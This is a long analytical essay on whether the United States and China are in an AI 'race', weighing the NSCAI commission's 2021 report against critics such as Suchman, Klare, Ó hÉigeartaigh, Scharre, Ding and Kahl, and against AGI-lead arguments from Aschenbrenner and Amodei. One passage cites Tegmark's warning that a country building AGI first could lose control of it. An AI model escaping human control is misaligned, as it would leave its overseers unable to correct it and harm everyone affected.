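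Allison and Schmidt also argue that AI particularly helps autocracies. They compare Xi's task of keeping 90 million Party members loyal with Jeff Bezos's task of keeping more than 100 million Amazon Prime subscribers. Amazon uses algorithms to learn what its customers want and to catch those who break the rules. Allison and Schmidt expect a ruling party, free of the constitutional limits that apply in the West, to find the same tools useful. In their view, AI will strengthen both countries' armed forces, but it "profoundly strengthens the governance system in only one country".

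However, being first does not make a country's rules good, and the American record in 2021 was mixed. Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* noted that the United States had no national privacy law, and that a judge had ordered the commission to open its meetings and records to the public after a privacy group sued. Four large technology companies had people on the commission, which raised the question of whose values it represented.

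The commissioners devoted a chapter, *Upholding Democratic Values*, to limits on the US government. They wrote that any new power for the state needs "wise restraints", warned that police use of facial recognition might be outpacing the rules for it, and urged agencies to disclose more about how they use AI. This answers the charge that they cared about surveillance only when China did it. But they said they would not "endeavor to draw all of the lines" on what is permissible, and they mainly proposed procedures, which a government could follow in full while still watching its citizens closely.

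The argument also requires democracies to act together. According to Malloy, Work told the Atlantic Council audience that Washington should limit export controls and relax its "Buy American" requirements because both alienate allies. He wanted to treat allies "as true allies and partners", which is harder if the goal is American supremacy.

### AGI and the decisive lead

The commissioners had set artificial general intelligence (AGI) aside in 2019. By May 2024, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) was urging the government to prepare for it and predicting that other nations would "undoubtedly strive to be the first to achieve it". Later that year, two writers outside the commission took the argument much further.

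Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI could plausibly match human AI researchers by about 2027.
2. A company could then run a vast number of copies, which might do a decade's worth of work on algorithms in a year or less.
3. The result would be superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.
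4. A lead of only a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's technology was against Iraq in 1991.

He concluded that American laboratories had to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the US government to take charge of AGI development before the end of the decade.

In October 2024, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente" strategy in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that joined. Eventually its rivals would find it better to accept the same terms than to keep competing. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Amodei added that a temporary lead might become lasting,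 because AI can help build better AI.

The commissioners thought only that a country which fell behind in AI would struggle to catch up. Aschenbrenner and Amodei think that the first to reach a certain level of AI might settle the contest for good. That would be something close to a finish line, so the race metaphor suits their argument better than the commission's. They also disagree with the earlier defenders about what will decide the contest. In 2020, Allison and Schmidt wrote that "brain power matters more than computing power" and saw China's huge supply of data as a major advantage. Amodei's strategy depends on computing power, and he is more hopeful about American chances because the United States and its allies control the best chips.

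The argument depends mainly on whether a lead in AI grows once AI does AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in January 2026 that AI was doing 90 percent of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. That is good evidence that AI can speed up its own development, but it does not show that the leader's advantage would grow, since a rival can also automate its research and can copy or steal the leader's discoveries. It is also doubtful that better AI would lead to military dominance over a rival that has nuclear weapons and can anticipate the threat.

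The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to US security interests. His main reason is that nobody knows how to control AGI, so the country that built it first could lose control of it, and everyone would suffer. Amodei and Aschenbrenner take this danger seriously, but reply that a comfortable lead would allow time for safety work.

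Amodei returned to the subject in January 2026 with *The Adolescence of Technology*. Its central demand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, is that democracies use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This would limit what governments may do with AI, whereas the commissioners had mostly offered procedures. Amodei's own argument makes such a limit more urgent, because if leading in AI brings as much power as he expects, it matters a great deal who holds that power inside the winning country.

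### Schmidt's change of aim

Schmidt came to oppose one version of this race. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They argued against a crash program for AGI modeled on the Manhattan Project. They accepted that superintelligence could bring decisive power, and therefore expected China to resist an American attempt to monopolize it. Beijing might sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks on AI training and in the extreme case with strikes on data centers. Washington could do the same to a Chinese project. They thought this mutual threat could deter both sides, and called it mutual assured AI malfunction. They still wanted the United States to compete, for example by making more of its own AI chips.

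The idea answers a question that Schmidt had left open in 2020. The nuclear rivalry had settled into a stalemate because neither superpower could attack without being destroyed, but Allison and Schmidt wrote that in AI they had "not been able to identify any analogous plateau". The 2025 answer is less secure than nuclear deterrence because governments can count missiles and detect test explosions but may badly misjudge how close a rival's laboratory is to superintelligence. It also differs sharply from the position of SCSP, which Schmidt chairs and which had written only ten months earlier that "the constant red-teaming of risks of escalation is counterproductive".

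In August 2025 Schmidt and Selina Xu criticized Silicon Valley's fixation with AGI in an essay for The New York Times. They said that nobody knew how soon AGI would arrive, and worried that the United States would fall behind China in using existing AI. Schmidt and Allison had made a related point in 2020, when they wrote that China would have the advantage if the coming decade was "an era of implementation".

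Schmidt still saw China as the competitor to beat, but a contest over using AI calls for different policies from a contest over inventing it. The two-generation lead in chips that the commission wanted matters less in a contest over use, because factories and hospitals can run AI on older chips.

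## The case that the report helped create the race it warned of

In 2025 Schmidt warned against one kind of AI race, but critics had argued since March 2021 that his own commission was helping to start an AI race. Some think that forecasting a race can bring it about. Others point out that several commissioners stood to gain from the forecast, or call the race with China a fiction. People who dislike the final report often make all these charges together, but each charge needs different evidence, and the first and last are hard to reconcile, since a race that the forecast brought about would be real.

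### A forecast that helps itself come true

Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist of technology who, as a researcher at Xerox in the 1980s, campaigned against automating the command of nuclear weapons. A month after the commissioners approved the final report, Suchman (2021), in *Six Unexamined Premises Regarding Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, listed what she thought they had taken for granted:

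1. National security comes from military advantage, which comes from dominance in AI.
2. The commission is independent and has no conflicts of interest.
3. AI is a coherent and new field of technology.
4. The United States is in an inescapable arms race with China.
5. Any threat from AI, or any weakness in it, is a reason to invest more.
6. Autonomous weapons are inevitable, and developing them is in America's interest.

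She wrote that the commissioners never acknowledged that "the NSCAI itself helps to create this arms race" by treating it as beyond question. In an interview in *AI and National Security* (Hendrix, 2021), she said that talking about arms races as if they were natural events helps create them, because investment follows from the talk. Once officials believe they are in a race, they see spending as necessary and stop asking whether to spend at all. Under her fifth premise, a system's failure becomes a reason for a bigger budget, which removes another chance to stop.

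Suchman's best example is the speed of war. The commissioners argued that AI would make war too fast for people to follow, so the United States needed more automation to keep up. But more automation also makes war faster. She thought the same warning could as easily have led them to propose international agreements to slow it down.

Similarly, in a bank run, depositors withdraw their money because they expect the bank to fail, and their withdrawals make it fail. For the final report to have worked this way, it must have led American officials to do things they would not otherwise have done, and Chinese officials must have responded with more than they already planned. Suchman was writing only a month after the report came out, so she could not have had evidence of either. China announced its 2030 goal a year before Congress created the commission, so the commissioners may have intensified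 the rivalry, but they did not start it. Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits them with a lasting influence on American policy and on who carried it out, but this concerns only the American side.

Suchman also used the term "arms race" loosely. Her evidence includes the commissioners' statement that the government must ensure the United States "wins this innovation competition", and a country can win an innovation competition by selling better software. The commissioners partly invited her reading, because they wrote in their introduction of governments and companies "racing to field" AI, and much of the report is about weapons. Still, her argument is much stronger for autonomous weapons than for AI in general.

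### Did the commissioners ignore de-escalation?

Suchman also claimed that the commissioners never discussed how to de-escalate the race. Taken literally, this is wrong, because they proposed talks with Beijing, a nuclear pledge, escalation tripwires and research on verifying arms control. At the CNAS event four days after the commissioners approved the report, the policy analyst Helen Toner called it "quite comprehensive" on the risks of military competition and referred the audience to it for a long list of them.

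Most of these proposals, however, deal with crises, while Suchman was writing about the competition itself. If the two navies agree on how their drones should behave near one another, a collision is less likely to become a war, but both countries can still build drones as fast as they like. The science and technology dialogue would not have slowed the competition either. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021), which set out the plan for the dialogue, offered cooperation only where it served the national interest, as part of a "properly sequenced" strategy that also protected critical technologies.

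The research on verification is the best counterexample to Suchman's claim, because countries can rarely agree to limit weapons unless they can check on each other. But the commissioners did not propose any limit on the number or power of AI weapons for the researchers to verify. It is therefore still fair to make the narrower claim that the commissioners said almost nothing about how the two countries might race less, though they did discuss how to keep a race from ending in war.

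Her view of the technology has aged badly. In the interview she described AI as data analytics with a mystifying name, and said that most people in the field recognized its limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes that by 2025 an OpenAI model had finished second in the world finals of a programming contest. Her argument about arms races works just as well if AI is powerful, because a race to build a powerful technology is probably more dangerous than a race to build an overrated one.

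### Klare's second Cold War

Michael Klare, a scholar of peace and security, was more concerned with what a race would do to the United States. In The Nation, he argued that the commissioners wanted the United States to beat China by becoming more like it. American technology firms can refuse military work, and in 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned their company to stop helping the Pentagon analyze drone footage. The commissioners proposed ways around this reluctance, including a part-time reserve of civilian programmers and a Digital Service Academy modeled on the military academies. They also wanted a second National Defense Education Act, named for the law Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik.

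Klare predicted that if the government adopted all the commission's proposals, leading universities would become outposts of the Pentagon, money for medical research and climate change would go to military technology, and a new arms race would follow "with little end in sight". That condition makes his predictions hard to test. Like Suchman, he wrote almost entirely about the American side, although an arms race needs a second country that responds.

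Klare read the report unfairly in places. He accused the commissioners of reviving the "gap" scares of the Cold War and of wanting to overtake China, though they mostly considered the United States already ahead. He also expected universities to drive out scholars with Chinese connections. But VentureBeat reported that the commissioners wanted to give a green card to everyone who earned a doctorate in AI at an accredited American university, which would have helped many Chinese researchers stay.

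Klare's argument about visas was stronger. The commissioners wanted stricter vetting to keep out researchers from institutions connected to the Chinese military, and he found it hard to imagine officials doing this without discriminating against Chinese scholars in general. His worry is reasonable, since the link between a Chinese university and the army can be remote and an official in a hurry will probably refuse doubtful cases. Klare conceded that some of the report has nothing to do with a cold war, such as its warnings about racial and gender bias in facial recognition.

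### Who gains from a race

The argument from interest is older than the final report. Meredith Whittaker, a former Google employee, co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. She called the industry's warnings about China "a really convenient narrative" because they imply that regulation, or a pause to think about ethics, would get in the way of winning. She was talking about technology companies in general and did not mention the commission.

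The AI Now Institute makes a later, more developed version of this argument. It argues that the race story brings American AI firms government support, lets them present any call for accountability as a threat to the national interest, and makes them seem too strategically important for the government to let them fail. According to the institute, companies first used the story mainly to resist regulation, and it later also came to justify subsidies, direct investment and export controls.

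The commission's membership fits this argument fairly well. When the commissioners approved the report, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to take over the whole company. Safra Catz ran Oracle, Eric Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientist, and Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business. Two other commissioners, Chris Darby and Gilman Louie, had led In-Q-Tel, a venture fund that invests for American intelligence agencies. Schmidt told a public meeting in January 2021 that "we ended up with a representative team of America". Suchman thought this absurd, and the list of members supports her view.

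The commissioners also asked the government to spend $40 billion on AI research. They called this a "modest down payment" and expected the government eventually to spend hundreds of billions. When Schmidt listed what the country needed to win, he began with "more money". Companies that sell computing power to researchers and government agencies would expect to receive some of this money.

CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while he chaired the commission. In August 2023 he founded White Stork, which develops AI attack drones for Ukraine, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*. Founding a company two years after the report is weak evidence of his motives in 2021. The investments he made as chair are more relevant, but they don't show that his advice would have been different without them.

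The commission partly recognized the problem. Horvitz and Moore abstained from chapter 2, on the foundations of future defense, and chapter 11, on AI innovation, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Abstaining makes sense when a commissioner's employer might win a particular contract or grant. It does much less to address the conflict that worries Suchman and AI Now, because the assumption that America must win affects the whole report, and both men approved the other chapters.

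### Motives and evidence

Defenders can reply that in 2021 hardly anyone understood large AI systems unless they worked for a company that built them or a government that wanted them. A commission without such people would have had fewer conflicts of interest but known less. The commissioners also listened to outsiders. According to the report's preface, the people they consulted in hundreds of discussions included ethicists, diplomats and academics. Those outsiders had no vote, however, and the commissioners could have asked them how to win the race without asking whether the US should enter it.

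The commissioners' motives also don't show that their claims were false. When readers can check a claim for themselves, the motives of the person making it matter little. But the ten-year forecast had little public evidence behind it, so it is sensible to trust the commissioners a little less on that point and to ask for better evidence.

The commissioners gave some advice that went against their own interests, which offers another test of the argument. They warned that the concentration of the AI industry in a few firms stifled competition and threatened American competitiveness, even though the commission included senior people from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They also recommended tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. Such controls can cost American companies money, and AI Now concedes that the race story has become "a double-edged sword" for some of them. By January 2025,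 Oracle, which Catz had led while she served on the commission, was among the firms complaining about new limits on chip exports. Those limits differed from the ones the commissioners had recommended, so the complaint is weak evidence about what Catz wanted in 2021, but it does show that a company cannot count on race policy to serve its interests.

AI Now's claim about public money fits the final report better than its claim about regulation. The commissioners openly asked for the money, but they did not campaign against rules for AI, and they asked for stricter reporting on how government systems affect civil rights. A more plausible complaint is that they asked for too few protections. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, said they should have insisted on civil rights protections before agencies widely used such systems.

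The argument from interest, if it is persuasive, also applies to the critics, though having an interest doesn't make either side wrong. Suchman sits on AI Now's advisory board. Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also funded two of the think tanks that, by Transformer's account, shaped the Biden administration's ideas about a race.

### A race with only one runner

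Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance at Cambridge, argued instead in the 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that the race Washington talks about does not exist, because China is not taking part. He concluded that the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

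Some of these actors run AI companies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, cites Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that a more democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI first. Another of these actors is the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a separate body that advised Congress in 2024 to fund a program like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. In an essay for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argue that the real race to AGI is between American companies, which use fear of Chinese AGI to justify it.

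They give several reasons to think China is not in this race. Most of Beijing's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close, and the leadership has not made it a national target. The government mainly wants companies to adopt AI so that the economy relies less on cheap exports. It has also put more effort into rules and safety, and it shows no sign of starting its own Manhattan Project. An article in Transformer, based on research its author did with Ó hÉigeartaigh, adds that Beijing has not tried to gather the country's computing power in one place, which a serious state program would need.

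This evidence is good but incomplete. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, three leading Chinese AI companies, have all said they want to build AGI, and China's five-year plan of March 2026 includes a cautious line about exploring paths to it. Rendall and colleagues think China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public", a necessary qualification because a government with a secret program would also say little.

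The larger problem with using the paper against the commission is that it is about a different claim. The passages that Amadori and colleagues quote from it deal with the lasting lead that Aschenbrenner and Amodei think possible. Ó hÉigeartaigh considers it plausible that AI will reach a point where one country could gain such a lead, but he denies that China is racing toward it. The commissioners never said that it was. They had set AGI aside in 2019, and in 2021 they warned that China might come to lead in ordinary AI, such as systems that run factories and find military targets.

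Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence about China may even support the commission's case. The commission wrote that whoever turned AI into applications first would have the advantage, and a government that pushes every industry to adopt AI is the sort of competitor it described. He and Loke themselves call competition between the two countries inevitable for now. Some years earlier, in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, he and Stephen Cave accepted that race rhetoric partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitious goals.

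His other claims do not depend on superintelligence, so they also apply to the commission. One, which AI Now also makes, is that people with an interest in the race promote the story. Another is that a false story about a race can start a real one, which is why he calls the fiction dangerous. If American officials believe that China is racing, they will restrict its access to technology and avoid cooperating with it. Chinese officials may then conclude that they have to race after all, and Washington would take that as proof that it had been right.

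One remark from 2025 offers a little evidence of how this could happen. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by saying that the United States is in a race for global dominance. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. The remark was about a document published four years after the commission's report, but it shows how American talk of a race can weaken the people in China who least want one.

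The critics' arguments also conflict here. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, four years of warnings from the commission and others had not drawn China into a race to AGI. Suchman could answer that the effect is slow, or that she meant a race over weapons. Both answers are possible, but the first cannot be tested yet, and the second needs evidence about Chinese weapons programs that neither she nor Klare offered. The United States is also less committed to racing than the rhetoric suggests. Rendall and colleagues point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that was sure it was in a race for dominance would be unlikely to do that.

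### What the critics wanted instead

Suchman wanted the commissioners to consider routes to security other than military and technological dominance, such as humanitarian aid and diplomacy. She also supported a ban on autonomous weapons, which by her count about 30 countries had endorsed, and urged Congress to debate the report with a wider range of experts before acting on it. Klare did not object to public money for AI in medicine. He wanted Congress to ask whether AI would decide future wars, and to supervise closely any AI device that could hurt people. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke, writing about a later debate, advised starting with the Chinese government's aims and looking there for risks on which both countries would cooperate. That advice would also have applied to the commission's chapter on China.

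The commissioners could not have done all of this. If they had answered Congress by questioning whether a technological advantage was worth having, they would probably have lost their audience. But within their mandate, they could at least have said what the United States would be willing to give up in AI if China gave up the same. The closest they came was the pledge on nuclear weapons.

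## The case for competing with China without calling it a race

Suchman and Klare wanted the United States to step back from the contest over AI. Paul Scharre, Jeffrey Ding, Colin Kahl and several other specialists want it to compete with China, but they think "race" misdescribes what the two countries are doing and leads officials to make worse decisions. It would be hard to accuse them of ignoring national security, since Scharre was director of studies at CNAS when he wrote on the subject in 2021 and Kahl ran policy at the Pentagon for the first two years of the Biden administration.

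### A technology with no finish line

A race has a finish line, and whoever crosses it first wins. Competition in AI is a race only if at some point one country has won and the other can no longer gain much. Electricity had no such point. Factory owners gained from it when they rewired their factories, whichever country had built the first power station. If the commissioners were right to class AI with electricity as a general-purpose technology, most of AI's benefits will go to countries where hospitals, farms and small manufacturers learn to use it, and a country could lead in invention and still gain less than its rival. A government that thinks it is in a race may then spend heavily on the best laboratory and neglect the firms that have yet to adopt an ordinary AI model.

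In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the economist Jason Furman compares the leading AI companies to carmakers raising their cars' top speed from 300 to 400 to 500 miles an hour. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else can manage with a car that does 100. Furman also doubts that one company will take most of the market, as Facebook did in social networking. People had to join Facebook because their friends were there, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT loses nothing if a colleague prefers Claude. This weakens the commission's argument for first-mover advantages, which relied on large platforms' ability to attract users.

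Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where it matters how a country's AI compares with its rival's and the second best "just may not work". The argument about electricity is therefore much weaker for some kinds of conflict than for the economy.

### Inventing and adopting

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has developed the economic argument furthest. In a book that Wellisz (2024) reviews in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading general-purpose technologies across many sectors. The rival theory is that they rise by dominating a few leading industries.

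Ding's testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* (2023), applied the idea to China. Ding distinguished a country's capacity to make breakthroughs from its capacity to spread them. The two usually go together, since the inventor has a head start in using an invention, but they can diverge. After the Second World War, analysts overestimated the Soviet Union because they looked at its science and paid too little attention to how slowly its industry adopted new methods. Ding thought Americans were repeating the mistake with China and named the commission as an example. The final report had supported its warning with shares of breakthrough papers and investment in start-ups, which measure invention.

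To test this, Ding sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into innovation and diffusion. China's average world rank was close to that of the United States on innovation (13.8 to 11.9) but much lower on diffusion (47.2 to 26.9). He also found that 159 American universities employed at least one researcher with a paper at a leading AI conference, compared with 29 in China, and that in 2018 American firms used cloud computing at more than twice the rate of Chinese firms.

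These figures need some caution because Ding sorted the indicators himself, and most of them describe older technology or general conditions for adoption rather than the use of AI. They also suggest that the United States is worse at adopting technology than at inventing it. By 2026 an opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, argued that China was probably ahead in spreading AI through its economy. If so, Ding's assessment of China was wrong or is now out of date, but his theory would give Americans more reason to worry than the commission did, because China would be winning the part of the contest that matters most under that theory.

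Ding told the senators that his testimony applied less to military power, where being first may matter more. But he noted that a military can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to spread it through its units.

### Testing for an arms race

Three months after the commission approved its report, Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, asked whether military AI met Michael Wallace's 1979 scholarly definition of an arms race. Wallace's definition requires two or more countries of comparable strength to increase military spending abnormally fast in response to each other. Defense budgets normally grow by 4 or 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race they grow by more than 10 percent, sometimes by 20 or 25.

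Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the other conditions but not the one about spending. An outside estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020 at $5 billion, or about 0.7 percent of its budget. Doubling that sum in a year would have increased the total budget by less than 1 percent. In a later podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the rivalry an "adoption competition".

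The test works well for battleships, but software costs so little that two countries could compete dangerously over it without much effect on their budgets. Scharre also gave no figure for China. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues used a different test and reached a similar conclusion. They did not yet see secrecy and technology controls like those of the nuclear arms race.

Scharre thought the competition was unsafe and considered it a security dilemma. He quoted a question that Robert Work, later the commission's vice chair, had asked in 2016: if America's competitors "go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly, how should the United States respond? Each side might automate more just to keep up, until neither could control the pace of a battle. Scharre compared this to high-speed trading, which has contributed to sudden market crashes. Regulators can halt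 trading for a few minutes when prices move too fast, but nobody has the authority to halt a war that way.

He also worried that armed forces would field AI before testing it properly. His example was the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. In April 2000 that effect caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that haste can be deadly, but the Osprey's developers were hurrying to meet a funding deadline, not to beat a foreign rival. A government could stop talking about a race and still put its engineers under that kind of pressure.

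Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" because other countries might respond by cutting corners. But he cited the commission as a model of how to compete while acknowledging the risks, and praised its chapter on autonomous weapons and its proposals for better testing.

### Overrating the rival

The race metaphor makes small changes in China's position seem decisive, so people have a reason to look for them. *Beyond The AI Arms Race* (Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding, 2018) argued that exaggerating China's strengths makes the debate more zero-sum, so that people see every Chinese gain as an American loss. It was a review of *AI Superpowers*, a book by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, who thought China would soon match or overtake the United States, partly because it had so much data.

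The reviewers answered that data are less like oil than Lee supposed, because a data set is mostly useful for questions about what it records. Records of what Chinese consumers read help a company predict what they will read next, but are of little use to a navy. China also tended to deliver less than it planned. Analysts had cited a $150 billion state fund for semiconductors as evidence of China's edge, but the fund had invested only $12 billion since 2014. The reviewers also quoted Schmidt's 2017 prediction that the Chinese would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. The first part was wrong by the account of his own commission, which still judged the United States to be ahead in 2021.

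The three reviewers still wanted the United States to fund basic research and act against illicit technology transfer. They warned that a return to a Cold War mindset could lead the country to deploy accident-prone weapons.

Ding and Toner returned to the subject after the release of ChatGPT. In *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess*, Toner, Xiao and Ding (2023) argued that Congress could regulate AI without handing the lead to China. Chinese researchers had told them that China's language models were at least two or three years behind. China's WuDao 2.0 had impressed journalists with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as OpenAI's GPT-3, but it combined several models, which inflated the count. Chinese developers also worked under stricter rules, and a draft regulation of April 2023 would have required them to verify the truth of their training data.

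Their estimate of the gap proved too large, as by 2026 most observers measured it in months. This weakens their conclusion less than one might expect. They had thought Beijing's heavy-handed rules might seriously hold Chinese companies back. If the companies narrowed the gap despite those rules, regulation may slow AI development less than its opponents fear. That inference depends on how strictly Beijing enforced the rules. A narrower gap also leaves the United States less room for any regulation that does slow its companies.

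### Several contests at once

A version of the argument from 2025 and 2026 keeps some of the language of racing but describes several races instead of one. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre counted at least five races with China, including races to innovate, to bring AI into national security organizations and the economy, and to shape the technology that other countries use.

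Kahl went further in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article. He argued that an advantage in one domain does not automatically carry over to another. American companies lead in the most capable models and have far more computing power, while Chinese companies might lead in cheap models for the rest of the world and in AI for factories and vehicles. He thought the most likely result was an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, in which each country leads in different areas and neither wins overall. Washington would then have to prepare for a long competition and talk to Beijing about shared risks. Kahl did not advocate relaxing, and he worried that the Trump administration's decision to sell better chips to China would help Chinese companies spread their technology.

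In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China specialist Kyle Chan said that the idea of a race "flattens everything". He described the Chinese as "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning they take AI very seriously but mostly want to apply it. R. David Edelman, a former White House official, compared this with 5G, where the United States built networks too but ended up depending on hardware made elsewhere.

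Edelman said Americans use the idea of a race mainly to justify policies after the fact, while in China it is "more baked into the dynamic", which is awkward for critics of the metaphor. Chan also wanted the United States to keep its lead in a few areas, especially cyber capabilities. If Beijing had the best hacking model first, it could test that model on American defenses.

### The Cambridge essays

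Most of these writers discuss how the metaphor affects the US and China. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Harding, Turobov and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Cambridge University, also covers its effects on the rest of the world. Verity Harding, the project's leader and a former head of global policy at Google DeepMind, accepts that countries will compete over AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*, she thinks that leaders who believe in a finish line nobody can locate will follow one rule: "don’t slow down, and don’t help anyone else speed up". In the same collection, the economist Diane Coyle argues that the metaphor harms middle powers because it makes their own interests in AI look like a choice between two sides.

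In Khalili (2026), *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster*, Harding told Wired that she wants a coalition that might include Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and Britain. She dates the turn toward race talk to around the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. That date is too late, because Zwetsloot and colleagues had found more than 50,000 Google results for "AI arms race" four years earlier.

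The historian Lawrence Freedman shows that domestic pressures can drive arms races as much as real geopolitical need, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). Wallace's definition excludes spending that comes from domestic forces, so it may leave out part of what keeps real arms races going.

### Is the quarrel only about a word?

Defenders of the commission can reply that it already understood these points, since it stressed the advantage of applying AI first and opposed a full break with China. Allison had also warned that China might overtake the United States "in applying AI". Even Ding cited the final report when he recommended training a broader AI workforce. On this view, the critics object only to the word "race", which the commissioners used to get Congress's attention.

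The reply shows that the commissioners knew about diffusion, but it is a weaker answer to Ding's complaint about evidence. A government that believes adoption matters most should measure adoption, and the commission instead set its clearest target for chips. The commissioners valued both invention and adoption but never decided which should guide policy when the two conflict, as they do when a restriction protects an American lead but deprives American firms of customers or cheap supplies.

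Dropping the word "race" also has a drawback, because "long-term competition" may make the same situation sound safer than it is. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, uses the word as a warning when he describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among companies and one between superpowers.

People who expect AGI soon have a more basic objection. If Aschenbrenner and Amodei are right that an early lead could become decisive, electricity is the wrong comparison and there may be a finish line. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues in reply that rivals will copy any breakthrough, citing the American nuclear monopoly, which lasted only four years. But nuclear bombs did not help design better bombs, so the precedent is a poor guide to whether a lead in AI would grow once AI does AI research.

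The best evidence on that question would be the size of the gap between the leading and following laboratories as AI takes over more of their research. If the gap keeps widening even though the followers copy the leaders, the case for a finish line becomes much stronger. The economic evidence would come from comparing productivity in countries that use AI widely with productivity in countries that only build the best models. It is too early to tell, since Furman saw large effects on investment by September 2026 but no very large effects on productivity. In cybersecurity, the test is whether defenders with a slightly older model can hold off attackers who have the newest.

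Each side should choose its measures in advance. According to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*, there are so many statistics on AI, and so little agreement about which matter, that selective use of them can support any story. Zilan Qian describes the same problem in Washington in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. Several people told Qian that the United States could safely slow down once it was further ahead of China, but nobody had a clear answer when Qian asked how far ahead would be enough.

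## Was the report right about China?

The commissioners claimed that China could overtake the United States in AI by about 2031 and that it was determined to. Readers often treat these as one claim, but a determined government can fail, and a country's companies can take the lead in a technology whatever their government planned. Judging the first claim requires looking at models, chips, money and the use of AI, while the second depends on China's plans and on what Beijing does when its aims conflict.

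### A test from 2021

*Is There an AI Cold War?* (Bryson and Malikova, 2021) tested the idea that the United States and China were the only two powers that mattered in AI. Bryson and Malikova submitted the paper two weeks after the commissioners approved the final report, but they were responding to European politicians and commentators, not the commission. A chart that circulated at policy conferences had made them suspicious of this idea. It showed the world's big platform companies as bubbles, and one version, shown to twenty Dutch ambassadors, labeled companies from all over Asia as "China".

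They listed every company that had registered at least two patents with the World Intellectual Property Organization in 2019, in a category that includes much of AI. Then they looked up each company's market value on 10 September 2020 and sorted the companies into four groups: the United States, China, the European Economic Area and everyone else. People who believed in an AI cold war often cited patents and market value, so any bias in the test probably favored their view.

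On both measures, the United States was far ahead of Europe, China and the "everyone else" group combined. "Everyone else" was far ahead of Europe and China combined, and Europe had about as many patents as China. These results did not look like a contest between two powers, and Bryson and Malikova concluded that people had exaggerated China's strength.

They admitted that both measures have gaps. They counted only international patents, and Chinese applicants file fewer than 10 percent of their applications abroad, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG. The missing patents may be worth less, since a company has good reason to file abroad if it expects to sell its invention there, but there are a great many of them. Huawei has no market value in the data because it isn't listed on a stock exchange. The German software company SAP is missing because it had fewer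 than two patents that year. The data also leave out most public research institutes and several countries known for their skill at cyberattacks.

The test is decent evidence against Schmidt and Work's statement that China was already a peer "in many areas", at least in business. It provides very little evidence about the forecast, because the forecast depended on how fast the gap was closing, and a single year of data cannot measure that.

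### The gap between the best models

The most common way to measure the gap today is by how long ago American models were as good as the best Chinese model is now. In a comparison that ran to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found that every leading model since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

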